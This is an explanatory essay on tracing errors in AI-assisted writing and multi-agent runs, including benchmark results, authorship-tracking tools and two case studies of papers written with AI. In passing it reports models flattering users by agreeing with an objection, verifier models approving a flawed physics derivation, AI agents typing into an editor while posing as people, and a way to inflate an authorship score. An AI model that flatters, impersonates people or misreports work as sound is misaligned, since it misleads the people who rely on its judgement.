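The best-known test is Who&When, which Zhang, Yin and colleagues released in 2025. It contains failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, in which experts labelled the agent responsible and the decisive step. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the best method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2% of the time, and that some methods did worse than random guessing.

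Scores have improved a lot since then. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (August 2026) identified the faulty step in 50.0% of cases and the responsible agent in 72.3%, after filtering out steps that were unlikely to matter. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) reached 46.7% for steps while using far less text than rival methods. It gave the model the correct answer to each task, which seems fair, since an investigator usually knows what was wrong with the result. The method found the step in 54.8% of the short runs, which average about nine steps, and 29.3% of the long ones, which average about 52. On LongRCA, a newer collection whose runs average 156 steps, the method found the step in only 23.6% of runs when it wasn't given the correct answers, though this was still the best result among the methods compared.

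Simply asking a strong model works about as well. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.6 Terra named the right step in 52.4% of short runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 39.3% of long ones. Models are much better at identifying the agent that made the error than the step where it occurred. In the long runs, Claude Opus 5 found the right agent 82.1% of the time but the right step only 35.7% of the time.

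The scores are far higher when researchers plant the errors. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simple program to rank the steps of a run by their words and letter patterns. It found 90.9% of the planted errors in the Who&When Pro collection, but only 27.1% and 37.5% of the decisive steps in two sets of natural failures.

The program probably didn't find the planted errors by following the reasoning. When Duan and colleagues hid the content words, it still found 86.8% of them, which suggests that planting leaves traces in the style of the text. When they tested it on kinds of agent system it had not seen in training, it found 49.0%, slightly fewer than always choosing the last step would have found. Guo, Long and Zhang discovered that the planted step could be identified from the log files in 636 of 811 runs from one system, and they removed the clue before running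 their own tests. Their method found 80.9% of the planted errors in that system's runs, but 54.0% of the errors in the short natural failures of Who&When and 31.0% in the long ones.

People can also disagree about where an error began. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), annotators marked the first false step in pieces of step-by-step reasoning. Any two of them agreed 86% of the time on whether there was an error, but only 43% of the time on exactly where it began and 64% to within one step. This makes an accuracy of 50% look better. But agreement can be much higher with clear guidelines. In *TrajAudit* (2026), a study of coding agents, two annotators marked the earliest decisive error and reached a kappa of 0.78, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement.

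### Testing a suspected step by repairing it

*TrajAudit*'s annotators then corrected the step they had marked, without looking at the reference solution, and let the agent continue from there. Most of this research leaves out this kind of check. *TrajAudit* treats the result as evidence that the step helped cause the failure, but not that it was the only cause.

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, May 2026) automated this approach. For each step of a failed run, a language model proposes up to three slightly edited replacements. The method redoes everything after the step with each replacement, and marks the step as responsible if any of them turns failure into success. It found a successful replacement for 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%), on tasks ranging from school maths to searching for medical information.

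That figure is weaker evidence about causes than it sounds. A repair needed only one success in three attempts, and a rerun may succeed by luck. For the web-search and medical tasks, which account for 181 of the 555 repairs, a language model predicted whether the repaired run would succeed, and no rerun was carried out. The paper gives conflicting accounts of how the repairs to maths problems, another 173, were tested. Bonagiri and colleagues checked 30 repairs from each of the two browsing benchmarks by hand, and around nine in ten held up.

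The model proposing the repairs was also given the correct answer and told not to use it directly. Withholding the answer lowered the repair rate by 21 points on the web-search questions, where the overall rate was only 21.9%, and by 6 points on the medical ones. So some repairs show only that someone who already knew the answer could have corrected the run.

Keeping records can also change the work. Bonagiri and colleagues' method required the agent to log its reasoning in labelled steps, which cut its accuracy on the maths problems from 88.1% to 75.0%. The repairs brought it back to 88.1%. The logging may therefore have caused some of the failures that the method explained.

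Even a flawless repair test depends on which replacements it allows. *HPFA* (Zhu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) defines the root cause of a failure as the earliest step whose correction can recover the outcome. If a replacement for the first step could contain the whole solution, the first step would always be the root cause. *HPFA* requires the replacement to be the same size of step as the original, and Bonagiri and colleagues prefer the smallest edit that works. These rules are sensible, but choosing them takes the same kind of judgement as deciding how careful a careful editor should be.

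### What carries over to human editors

Editors, too, can introduce an error, pass it on or repair it. An editor who polishes the sentence containing the bad comparison passes the error on. If the draft said only that trainees earned more than other people, and she changed this to say that the course raised their earnings, she introduced the error. An investigator who assumes that errors come from the model and that editors only miss them would wrongly blame the model in the second case.

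The accuracy figures apply less well to co-written text. A co-written analysis may have only five steps, which makes the step that caused the error easier to find than in a log of 156. But an agent's log contains everything the agent wrote and did, while an edit history leaves out whatever the editor noticed and decided to ignore. It is also unclear how well a method trained to recognise agents' mistakes from their wording would work on a person's deletions.

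Models identify the right agent more often than the right step, which helps the city somewhat because it mostly wants to know whose work to look at. But a model that names the right party half or even three quarters of the time is reliable enough only to suggest where to start, so its answer shouldn't go into anyone's personnel file.

Planted errors remain the best way to compare editors, since the investigator knows where they are. The results from Who&When Pro point to the risk that an editor may catch a planted error because it reads differently from the text around it, and still miss errors that arise naturally. Reusing real errors found in earlier drafts is safer.

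CausalFlow's rule of one success in three works badly for judging people. Several referees together catch more than any one of them would, so an investigator who asks three referees and counts a single success will often class a flaw as catchable even though most referees would miss it. The share of comparable editors who catch the flaw is a much better measure of whether this editor fell short.

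The editors being compared should also work under similar conditions. If the original editor had 20 minutes, her colleagues should get 20 minutes too. The investigator can then give a second group two hours with the same draft. If most editors miss the bad comparison in 20 minutes but catch it in two hours, whoever set the deadline also contributed to the error, and the calculation should include them as a fourth contributor.

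## What can chat logs and edit histories prove?

A replay test starts from the original prompt and draft, so it only works if someone saved them. A *process record* is the set of saved prompts, drafts and edits that an investigator can use to reconstruct how a text was written. If the city's analyst deleted her conversation with the model, the investigator can only ask her where the bad comparison came from, and she may answer honestly and still be wrong.

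### How well people remember what was theirs

In *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026), 184 people came up with five short ideas for each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the ocean, and wrote a sentence about each idea. They used a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences, in every combination. About a week later, the researchers showed them their 40 sentences mixed with 20 they had never seen. For each sentence they remembered working on, participants said whether they had used AI for the idea and for the wording. Fewer than one in ten had guessed that the second session would test their memory.

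| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Person | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Person | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

When participants had put an AI idea into their own words, they usually remembered the idea as their own, so they identified its source less accurately than the 50% expected from guessing. Their confidence in these answers averaged 80 out of 100 and barely predicted whether they were right. When the AI had put a participant's idea into words, participants credited the idea to the AI about a third of the time. An analyst who relies on memory could therefore attribute the model's mistake to herself or her own mistake to the model.

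The task was hard in ways that office work isn't. Participants produced 40 small ideas in one session, and in the memory test they saw the sentences but not the ideas. An analyst would probably remember the main comparison in a report better than a three-word idea about plastic. But a report also contains many minor choices, and an investigation may begin months later. Zindulka and colleagues suggest that teachers and reviewers ask for logs along with the finished work. That seems wise, because someone who writes a disclosure from memory can make mistakes without meaning to.

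### How CoTrace scores a conversation

A log shows the order of events. If the analyst's prompt never mentions people who didn't enrol and the model's first draft does, the comparison first appeared in the draft. Other influence is harder to see. If a model offers three options and the user picks one, the choice appears in the log as the user's instruction.

Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, built a system called CoTrace to measure this kind of influence. CoTrace uses a language model to identify from the conversation what the user and the assistant are trying to produce, and to split that goal into requirements, which are conditions small enough to check with a yes or no. The model also splits each message into single actions. An action is a *shaper* if it proposes or changes a goal or requirement, and an *executor* if it carries one out.

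The judge then scores the influence of each action on each requirement. Direct influence, such as stating or revising the requirement, scores 4 or 5. Indirect influence, such as asking a question that leads the other party to state it, scores 1 to 3. An unrelated action scores 0. The contribution of speaker *p*, in role *ρ*, to requirement *r* is

M(p, ρ, r) = Σ I(a → r),

where I(a → r) is the influence score of action *a*, and the sum covers every action that speaker *p* took in role *ρ*. Adding these totals across all the requirements gives each party's contribution to the whole goal.

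Suppose three chat turns produced the requirement "The report compares trainees with people who never enrolled". The scores here are invented.

| Turn | Action | Role | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The analyst asks for a report on whether the scheme raised earnings | Shaper | 1 (indirect) |
| 2 | The model offers to compare trainees with people who never enrolled | Shaper | 3 (indirect) |
| 3 | The analyst tells it to make that comparison | Shaper | 5 (direct) |

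The analyst's total as shaper is 1 + 5 = 6 and the model's is 3, so the model gets a third of the credit. Counting only explicit instructions would have given it none. But an investigator looking for the origin of the error should start with turn 2, because the model proposed the bad comparison, even though the analyst scored higher.

CoTrace might miss the error if the model had chosen the comparison without asking. Its instructions tell the judge not to count a draft's content, advice or methods of implementation as requirements, so the model would probably appear to be carrying out the analyst's request.

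### Who shaped the details?

Kim, Mindel and colleagues applied CoTrace to 638 public conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. Models accounted for 11–26% of the goal-shaping, depending on the kind of task, and at least 96% of the execution. They rarely set the overall aim but contributed a much larger share of the detailed requirements. In data analysis, they eventually introduced more requirements than users. Many of the conversations involved older models, such as GPT-4o, so the shares may be different now.

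A model that shapes only a few of a report's goals can still make the decision that ruins the report. An analyst may choose the topic, the audience and the length, but leave the choice of comparison group to the model. Vague instructions make this more likely. In simulations where language models also played the users, the assistant contributed 70% of the requirements when the users were made vague, up from 31%.

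Ten people planned trips with a chatbot and rated their own contribution and the model's before and after seeing CoTrace's analysis. Afterwards, they rated their own part in the execution 1.8 points lower on a five-point scale. Nine of the ten said they had noticed something new about the collaboration. The change doesn't prove that the second ratings were more accurate, because the numbers on the screen may have influenced the participants.

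One participant complained that the tool gave her no credit for choosing among the model's suggestions. An editor could make the same complaint, since much of editing is deciding what to leave alone.

In a smaller test, two graduate students acted as teaching assistants and reviewed the same students' chat logs. They saw broadly similar patterns of AI use, but one gave a student's work 0 and the other left its score at 100. The graders needed a rule about how much help was acceptable, which chat logs can't provide.

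The judge also makes mistakes. One of the researchers checked more than 160 items from each stage and found 92–97% of them correct. This check covered only items the judge had extracted, so it doesn't measure how many the judge missed. Of the nine wrong influence labels, six credited the wrong party. In some of these cases, a user set a broad goal, the model worked out the specific requirement, and the judge gave the user the main credit.

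The attributions also depend on which model is the judge. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, traced 77% of requirements to the assistant, while GPT-5.2 traced only 37% to it. The main findings held when the researchers randomly corrupted up to 30% of the labels. But random errors tend to cancel out over hundreds of conversations, and an investigator usually has only one to examine.

### Why word counts and prediction scores fail

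The number of words a person typed can be a poor measure of their contribution to the reasoning. A student can type every word of an essay whose thesis came from a model. A tiny edit can matter more than a thousand accepted words, as when an editor changes "trainees earned more" to "the course raised earnings", which makes it a causal claim.

A more sophisticated measure, which Xie and colleagues proposed in 2026, asks how well the prompt predicts the final text. If the prompt makes the text much easier for a language model to predict, the person presumably supplied much of its information. The score is

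1 − (surprise with the prompt ÷ surprise without it).

Surprise, measured in units called nats, is high when the model gave the actual words a low probability. If a text has 100 nats of surprise without the prompt and 40 with it, the prompt accounts for 60 of the 100, so the score is 0.6, or 60% human. The score falls as the person supplies less, from a full draft to a summary, a title and a bare subject.

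Amin, Lu and Yin (2026), in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, found an easy way to inflate a score that credits the prompt for making the text more predictable. They asked seven models to write 300 news articles each from a title and to include eight random strings, such as PX-7A9-A11. Such a string is almost impossible to predict without the prompt and almost certain with it, so copying it raises the score a lot. Average scores rose by 13 to 27 percentage points. In a smaller test, a title plus random strings scored higher than a prompt that supplied the article's key ideas.

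The score also depends on which prompt the evaluator has. Articles by DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 85% human when the evaluator had the full prompt, but only 15% when it had just the request without the strings. A company with the complete record and a teacher who saw only what the student typed could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same text.

The arithmetic explains why a few strings matter so much. Suppose an article carries 400 nats and scores 0.40, and a list of random strings at the end carries 100 nats and scores 0.95. The whole document scores

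(0.8 × 0.40) + (0.2 × 0.95) = 0.51.

The strings add 11 points because the score weights each passage by how surprising it is, regardless of how much it matters to the argument. A bad inference written in ordinary words could get very little weight.

A chat log looks the same whether an analyst wrote her own prompt or pasted one that a different model wrote, and better scoring can't fix this. If her true contribution is 0.8 in the first case and 0 in the second, any method that uses only the log must give both the same score. A score of 0.4 keeps the worst-case error smallest, but it is still off by 0.4 in both cases. CoTrace has the same limit because it credits each message to whoever sent it. Estimates could still be accurate on average in an office where nearly everyone writes their own prompts, but a disputed report may be an exception.

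### Showing readers how a text was made

Even a complete log is hard to use. *DraftMarks* (Siddiqui, Nasseri and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that shows the history in the text itself. Masking tape marks passages that AI generated, stacked tape shows that the writer prompted repeatedly, and smudges mark changes of tone. A reader can click on eraser crumbs to see the prompt.

In a test with 70 people, half read an essay in DraftMarks, and the other half read it with the AI's sentences highlighted and the chat log alongside. Everyone then answered seven questions about the essay and how the writer had worked with AI. The DraftMarks group averaged 4.29 correct answers and the other group 2.86. So giving people a chat log doesn't mean they will understand what happened, and a better display helps. But the test used only one 600-word essay, and no one had to find a reasoning error.

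DraftMarks treats text as human-written if it can be matched to keystrokes, and as AI-generated otherwise. Text pasted from another application counts as AI-generated even if it came from the writer's own notes, while an AI answer that she retypes would count as hers. One academic reviewer told Siddiqui and colleagues that AI help with wording didn't matter, but that AI help in the idea phase did. Keystrokes and people's memories are both poor evidence of what happened in that phase.

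Disclosure schemes ask the author to describe the process instead. In *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, Xexéo (2026) objects that "AI was used" can mean anything from correcting spelling to devising an argument. He proposes three basic ratings (form, generation and evaluation) and three optional ones, which authors can apply to a whole document or a single paragraph. The table shows how he rated his own paper.

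| Facet | Question | Rating of his own paper |
|---|---|---|
| Form | How far did editing change the text? | F4: restructured throughout |
| Generation | How did the text come about? | G4: repeated conversation with AI |
| Evaluation | Who checked it? | E3: a person reviewed all of it |
| Intent | Why did the author use AI? | I4: help with concepts or argument |
| Control | Who directed the work? | C2: a person guided the AI |
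| Traceability | Can others reconstruct the process? | T2: some prompts or excerpts available |

This is far more informative than a yes or no, and it separates writing a text from checking it. But the city could honestly rate its training report E3 because the editor reviewed the whole report, and the rating wouldn't show whether she tested the comparison. Xexéo also warns that adding categories brings fatigue and false precision. Authors must also rely on memory unless they consult a log when choosing the ratings.

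### Surveillance and working off the record

The most detailed records capture much more than prompts. *Humanly* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a writing platform that logs typing, pasting, AI use and when the writer leaves the window. The platform then issues a digitally signed certificate, which lets a reader detect later changes to the signed details. But a valid signature doesn't show that the recorded history is true or complete, as *Who Wrote This?* (2026) points out.

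Humanly also tries to detect AI agents that type into the editor as if they were people. It caught 17 of 20 agents and wrongly flagged none of 17 people. Seventeen people are too few to establish that false flags are rare, because a detector that wrongly flagged 16% of people would still clear all 17 about once in 20 tries. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a writer can retype text from an outside AI, dictate it or move it from another device.

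Some writers who tried Humanly were uneasy about such detailed recording. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Plotania* that showing fiction-style co-writers the AI's contributions made them more aware of its role, but also made them anxious about identity and led them to use AI less.

Using less AI isn't always better. In the Indian study of eye surgeons, answers written from scratch were harmful more often than those based on AI drafts.

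Managers who use logs to decide whom to punish give people a reason to work outside the logged system. An analyst might ask her naive questions on her phone and type only the polished result into the office system. In the log, she would appear to be the source of a comparison that a model had proposed. A colleague who did all his work in the office system would look worse, even if he had been more careful.

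Recording less detail would ease some of these worries. *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* (2026) reports that the timing of contributions distinguishes work delegated entirely to AI from real work almost perfectly, wrongly flagging under 0.5% of real work. But timing couldn't reliably identify ordinary collaboration, which is how most co-written analyses are produced. To trace a bad inference, an investigator needs the prompts and drafts themselves.

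Readers who tried DraftMarks thought writers should control what it captures. That protects privacy but also lets a writer remove the one exchange that matters. An office could reasonably compromise by saving prompts and drafts automatically, leaving out keystrokes, and opening the record only after someone finds a serious error. Staff should know these rules in advance. Some people would still find ways to work without being recorded, but they would have less reason to.

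### Origin and understanding

With a complete record of the training report, the investigator could show that the prompt assumed a rise in earnings, that the bad comparison first appeared in the model's draft, and that the editor never changed that sentence. This would clear the editor of introducing the error. The investigator would still need a replay test to find out whether a neutral prompt would have prevented it.

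The record would show much less about what the editor understood. An editor who studied the comparison and wrongly judged the two groups similar would leave the same edit history as one who scrolled past it. Timing wouldn't reliably distinguish the two either, since a document can be open for 20 minutes while its editor is on the phone.

A recorded approval has the same weakness. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026), which includes an account of how its author wrote it with Claude, treats an editorial approval, a captured conversation and a notary's receipt as separate records, none of which proves the others. The director's approval of the training report shows that she approved it, but she may not have read it.

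The editor could add a note while editing, such as "I kept this comparison because both groups had similar earnings before the course." An investigator could check that reason against the data. But a model can write such a note as easily as the report, so the note is weak evidence that the editor understood the comparison.

*Who Wrote This?* suggests oral explanation as another source of evidence. A colleague could ask the editor to explain, without the model's help, why people who never enrolled are a fair comparison for people who finished the course. This needs to happen before the report goes out, because once the city has found the flaw, the editor will be able to explain it whether or not she understood it when she let it through.

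## Who was at fault in two published papers written with AI?

Two papers from 2025 show how much readers can determine about who was at fault from a partial record of how a paper was written. In each case a person worked openly with a language model, critics found serious faults, and outsiders argued about who had made them. The first is a physics paper in a refereed journal, and the second is a reply to a paper by Apple researchers. The reply's author says he meant it as a joke.

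### How GPT-5 came to propose a physics paper

Steve Hsu, a theoretical physicist at Michigan State University, tests AI models by asking about work he knows well. In *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI*, he describes asking several of them about a paper he wrote in 2014 on nonlinear quantum mechanics.

Quantum mechanics describes a system by its *state* and uses a rule, the Hamiltonian, to work out how the state changes. The standard theory is linear because this rule doesn't depend on the state, whereas in a nonlinear theory it does. The 2014 paper argued that nonlinear rules would instantly entangle distant objects, so that physicists could no longer describe either one separately.

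GPT-5 summarised the paper well, and Hsu kept asking it questions. The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri, in *AI's First Physics Paper*, notes that Hsu gave the model a big hint by suggesting it look at the state of the entire field. GPT-5 then suggested an old approach developed by Sin-Itiro Tomonaga and Julian Schwinger, and wrote out the equations that became the core of the new paper. Kajuri thinks the hint led fairly naturally to that approach, but that using it to test nonlinear theories was a neat and apparently new idea.

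The test relies on the fact that relativity has no universal "now". Physicists can slice spacetime into successive moments in many ways, and their predictions shouldn't depend on the slicing. Take two points, *x* and *y*, too far apart for light to travel between them in time. Moving the slice forward at *x* and then at *y* should give the same state as doing it in the other order:

[δ/δσ(*x*), δ/δσ(*y*)] Ψ = 0.

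Here Ψ is the state, δ/δσ(*x*) is its change when the slice moves forward slightly at *x*, and the square brackets mean the result of moving the slice in one order minus the result in the other. In a nonlinear theory, moving the slice at *y* changes the state, which may change the rule at *x*. GPT-5's version of the test has an extra term to account for this.

Hsu used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen-Max, with some model instances generating steps and others verifying them. According to The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea*, he also used DeepSeek V3.1 and Grok-4 in the final rounds. Kajuri explains that the models go back and forth a few times, and their agreement counts as a sign that the idea is good.

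Referees for *Physics Letters B* then approved the paper. The chapter list for *Theoretical Physics With Generative AI*, an episode of Hsu's podcast *Manifold*, labels one test case, a model by David Kaplan and Surjeet Rajendran, "referee-driven", which suggests that a referee asked for it to be added.

### A test for the wrong property

Hsu (2025), in *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics*, applied the test to three nonlinear theories. Jonathan Oppenheim (2025), in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence*, compared each with a linear theory built the same way. In the table, O and P are quantities an experimenter could measure at a point, and G limits *y* to the past of *x*. Angle brackets mean the average value in the current state, which makes a rule nonlinear. Summing each expression over all points gives the Hamiltonian.

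| What the rule combines | Linear version | Nonlinear version |
|---|---|---|
| One point at a time (local) | O(*x*): passes | ⟨O(*x*)⟩ O(*x*): passes |
| Two points at the same moment | O(*y*) P(*x*): fails | ⟨O(*y*)⟩ P(*x*): fails |
| A point and its past | G(*x*, *y*) O(*y*) P(*x*): fails | G(*x*, *y*) ⟨O(*y*)⟩ P(*x*): fails |

The result differs between rows but never between the linear and nonlinear versions. So the test detects whether a theory is local, which isn't the question in the paper's title.

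This matters because the local nonlinear theory passes the test even though it conflicts with relativity. Suppose Alice and Bob each hold one of two entangled particles whose spins always point in opposite directions. Bob's particle obeys a local nonlinear rule whose strength depends on the average value of its spin. Before either particle is measured, that average is zero and the rule has no effect. If Alice measures her particle and finds it pointing up, Bob's now points down, so the average becomes −1 and the rule takes effect. Her measurement has instantly changed the rule's effect on a particle that may be light years away.

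A spin that already points straight down wouldn't visibly move. But if Alice measures along a tilted axis instead, the rule rotates Bob's spin one way for one of her results and the opposite way for the other. Over many pairs these effects don't cancel, so Bob can work out which axis she chose, and Alice can signal to him faster than light. Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski identified this problem in 1990 and 1991.

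Hsu wrote that the local theory is acceptable if *microcausality* holds, meaning that the order of operations at two distant points makes no difference. He then argued that nonlinear evolution destroys microcausality, and his conclusion about local nonlinear theories depends entirely on that argument.

### Hsu's critics disagree about what went wrong

Oppenheim missed the flaw at first. His post *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025) originally called the paper unnecessary because Gisin and Polchinski had already answered its question, but he saw no reason to think it was wrong. On 7 December he added an update saying that the test had nothing to do with nonlinearity.

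Hsu replied in the comments that the Kaplan–Rajendran model fails the test, although its creators believe it avoids the faster-than-light signals that Gisin and Polchinski described. Hsu suggested that the new conditions might be more powerful than Oppenheim thought. Hsu also defended examining the subject more closely, since physicists still propose nonlinear theories.

Kajuri takes a middle view. He accepts that the test detects nonlocality, but thinks this makes it useful, because the nonlocality in the Kaplan–Rajendran model is hard to see. He considers the microcausality argument inconclusive and suspects that its conclusion is false. He points out that GPT-5 overlooked a much older result by Torre and Varadarajan, who showed that evolving a quantum field through arbitrary slices generally breaks down in more than two dimensions. He left open whether some version of the test could survive.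 Hsu answered that the Torre–Varadarajan result concerns evolution between distant slices, whereas his test concerns tiny steps.

A more formal challenge followed in February 2026, when Lajos Diósi's *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"* argued that Hsu's central claim is incorrect. Nonlinear evolution depends on the starting state, but for any given starting state it acts on measurable quantities as an ordinary unitary transformation, which preserves microcausality. The local nonlinear theory therefore passes Hsu's test without any further condition.

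Diósi's *Unitary equivalence of Schrödinger and Heisenberg pictures survives in nonlinear quantum mechanics* (2026) has since given a general proof for rules that depend on the state through average values. *A relativistic gravitisation of quantum theory?* (2026) states that the argument that nonlinear theories typically fail this kind of test has been rebutted, and that locality is the real criterion. Hsu doesn't seem to have published a correction or a formal reply, though Diósi thanks him for helpful correspondence.

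Diósi and Oppenheim both reject Hsu's argument about local theories, but they disagree about the test. Oppenheim says the test is bad because the local nonlinear theory passes it despite violating relativity. Diósi says the theory's evolution is compatible with every slicing of spacetime, and that faster-than-light signals appear only when somebody makes a measurement. He therefore thinks the test is correct about the evolution but doesn't cover measurement.

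Who introduced the error depends on whether Oppenheim or Diósi is right. If Oppenheim is right, the error began when GPT-5 proposed the test. If Diósi is right, GPT-5's test was fine and the error was in the argument about microcausality, which may have come from someone else.

### Who introduced the physics error, and who let it through?

It is unclear who first made the microcausality argument, and Kajuri isn't sure whether to blame the AI for it. Hsu says he used models extensively to perform calculations and generate the finished paper, so a model may have drafted that section. But the argument also draws on his earlier work, which he asked the models about first. Diósi objects that the instant entanglement in that work came from a rule that was already nonlocal, so the result doesn't carry over to local rules. The faulty premise may therefore have come from Hsu.

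According to Aigazine, Hsu's screenshots show GPT-5 explaining why a rule that depends nonlinearly on the global state must depend on the slicing. If this second-hand description is accurate, the overly broad claim was there from the beginning. But GPT-5 had just discussed Hsu's earlier paper and may have been extending that paper's conclusion. The complete conversation and the successive drafts of the microcausality section would show who wrote the argument first. A replay test could check whether GPT-5 makes the same claim when nobody mentions the earlier paper, although its training data may include that paper.

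The record is much clearer about accountability. Hsu signed the paper alone and states in it that he checked everything and takes full responsibility. Whether he deserves blame depends on what a careful physicist would have noticed. He cited Gisin and Polchinski, and his own calculations showed that the local theory passed under a condition where the other two theories still failed. But Oppenheim, an expert with no stake in the paper, needed a second look.

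The paper's acknowledgement says that Hsu used the models mainly to check results, format the text and explore related work. It doesn't mention that GPT-5 supplied the main idea, which Hsu disclosed in a companion article. Gary Ruben, commenting on Peter Woit's *Theoretical Physics Slop* (2025), found the omission surprising and thought it might break the journal's rules. Anyone who read only the journal version would be wrong about where the idea came from. Even so, Oppenheim and Kajuri praise Hsu's openness, and without the companion article outsiders would have had little to investigate.

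The verifying models missed the error. Oppenheim later asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to review the paper, and none of them identified the flaw until he pointed it out. GPT-5.1 then called his challenge "exactly the right one". Models readily agree with users, so this is weak evidence that it understood the objection.

The later models reacted differently in other ways. Gemini called the paper a breakthrough until Oppenheim mentioned the earlier work, while GPT-5.1 wrote without prompting that the paper contributed nothing new. Today's models might do better, but the critiques are now public, so a model that finds the flaw may be repeating them.

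Fault also depends on what Hsu asked the verifiers to do. A model told to check a derivation could correctly approve each line even if the resulting equation answers the wrong question. But if Hsu asked whether the test could tell linear theories from nonlinear ones, the verifiers failed at their task. The prompts and replies from the verification rounds would show which happened.

The referees also missed the problem, though the request for the Kaplan–Rajendran case suggests that at least one of them engaged with the physics. Adding that case made the pattern Oppenheim noticed easier to see, because the paper then had two nonlocal theories that fail its test and a local one that passes. The referees' reports and Hsu's replies would show whether anyone questioned the microcausality argument before publication.

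Readers were the final check. Greg Brockman of OpenAI promoted the paper as a milestone, which spread the faulty argument widely but also attracted Oppenheim, who found the flaw within days of Hsu's announcement. Most papers get less attention from experts, so a similar error in an obscure paper could easily survive for years.

Oppenheim also wrote his critique with AI. He had Claude Opus 4.5 polish his rough draft and simulate a round of peer review, even though it was one of the three models that had missed the flaw. This was reasonable, because he already had the objection and mainly needed help presenting it. But his reference list puts Hsu's article in volume 862 of the journal, while Diósi's list puts it in volume 872. If Diósi is right, either Oppenheim or Claude could have made the error, and only the rough draft would show which.

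### A joke that readers took for research

In June 2025, Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which reported that the accuracy of leading AI models collapsed on harder versions of certain puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another. A stack of *N* disks needs at least 2<sup>*N*</sup> − 1 moves, so eight disks take 255.

A reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, soon appeared under the names of C. Opus (the model Claude Opus 4) and Alex Lawsen. It mainly argued that the models had failed because the answers were too long to write out, not because the models couldn't reason. It also pointed out that some of Apple's River Crossing puzzles, in which a small boat must ferry a group across a river, were impossible to solve.

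The reply went viral. According to The Decoder, Lawsen explained that he had written it as a joke, that it was full of errors, and that its spread was "kind of scary". In an essay quoted by Kellogg (2025) in *Claude's rebuttal to Apple's recent paper went viral*, Lawsen says a researcher told him that conference submissions of about this quality were common. He concluded that what he had meant as obvious satire looked just like papers people submit in earnest, and realised that he had "messed up".

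### What changed in version 2

The second version of *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) lists Lawsen as the only author. He says that Claude deserved to be first author, but that the site's rules don't allow it. He also corrected the central calculation of how many *tokens*, or short chunks of text, a solution takes up.

Version 1 assumed that a model has to write out every move so far at each step, so its output would grow with the square of the number of moves. Commenters pointed out that models normally write only the final list. The table compares the two versions at ten tokens per move.

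| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Listed authors | C. Opus and A. Lawsen | A. Lawsen |
| Tokens needed for 8 disks | About 326,000 | About 2,550 |
| Largest puzzle that fits in 64,000 tokens | 6–7 disks | 12–13 disks |
| Main reason given for the failures | Not enough room | Models stop early |

In a second mistake, version 1 gave five tokens per move in the text but used ten in the formula. This hardly matters, because using five in the formula would raise version 1's limit by only half a disk.

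The assumption about length matters far more. Most of the models collapsed before nine disks, which would make sense if they ran out of room at about seven. But according to the corrected calculation, they had room for at least 12. Lawsen acknowledges this and proposes that models choose to stop early, citing an output in which a model said it would stop to keep the answer from getting too long. He writes that the overall conclusion is unchanged, but the corrected calculation no longer supports it.

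The new explanation is weaker. Shin (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, points out that it doesn't fully explain why models in Apple's paper still failed at about the same point when given the exact method for solving the puzzle. Lawsen also reports that models did very well when asked for a short program to solve a 15-disk puzzle, though he ran too few trials for a proper statistical test. Writing such a program shows that a model knows the method, but Apple's team had already supplied the method and found that models had trouble carrying it out.

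Other errors survived the revision. Version 2 still states that models got zero marks for correctly recognising that the River Crossing puzzles were impossible, but gives no example of a model that did so. The first item in its reference list still gives Apple's paper the identification number of a DeepSeek paper. A reader could find the wrong number in a minute, but the missing evidence is harder to notice because the River Crossing claim sounds right.

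### Who made the mistakes in the joke?

Marcus's *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper* cites critics who had found several mathematical errors in the reply. Lawsen says most commenters insisted that its mistakes must be AI hallucinations, but he attributes the worst one to a human. By his account, Claude wrote the relevant section of an early draft and correctly assumed that the length grows in proportion to the number of moves. A person who commented on that draft before publication then suggested the incorrect assumption that replaced it. If he is right, someone who was supposed to catch errors introduced the biggest one.

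The early draft and the comment would confirm or refute this. They would also help show whether Lawsen or Claude turned the suggestion into a formula and so confused five tokens with ten.

In his contribution statement, Lawsen says he supplied the high-level idea, ran the experiments and gave feedback, while Claude did most of the writing. He also says he noticed the key mistake in Apple's paper, the impossible River Crossing puzzles. That is the strongest point in the reply and, unlike the token calculation, it needed no correction. By his account, then, people were responsible for both the best point and the worst error. A saved copy of the conversation with Claude would be better evidence than his word, since people often misremember which ideas were theirs.

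The most important missing evidence is the first prompt. Claude's errors were failures if Lawsen asked for a serious rebuttal and later decided the result was funny, but not if he asked for a parody full of bad arguments. The information he has made public is consistent with both. He calls the paper a joke, but he also ran experiments, collected comments before publication and corrected the calculation afterwards, and version 2 isn't marked as satire. The paper may have been a joke that contained some arguments he believed.

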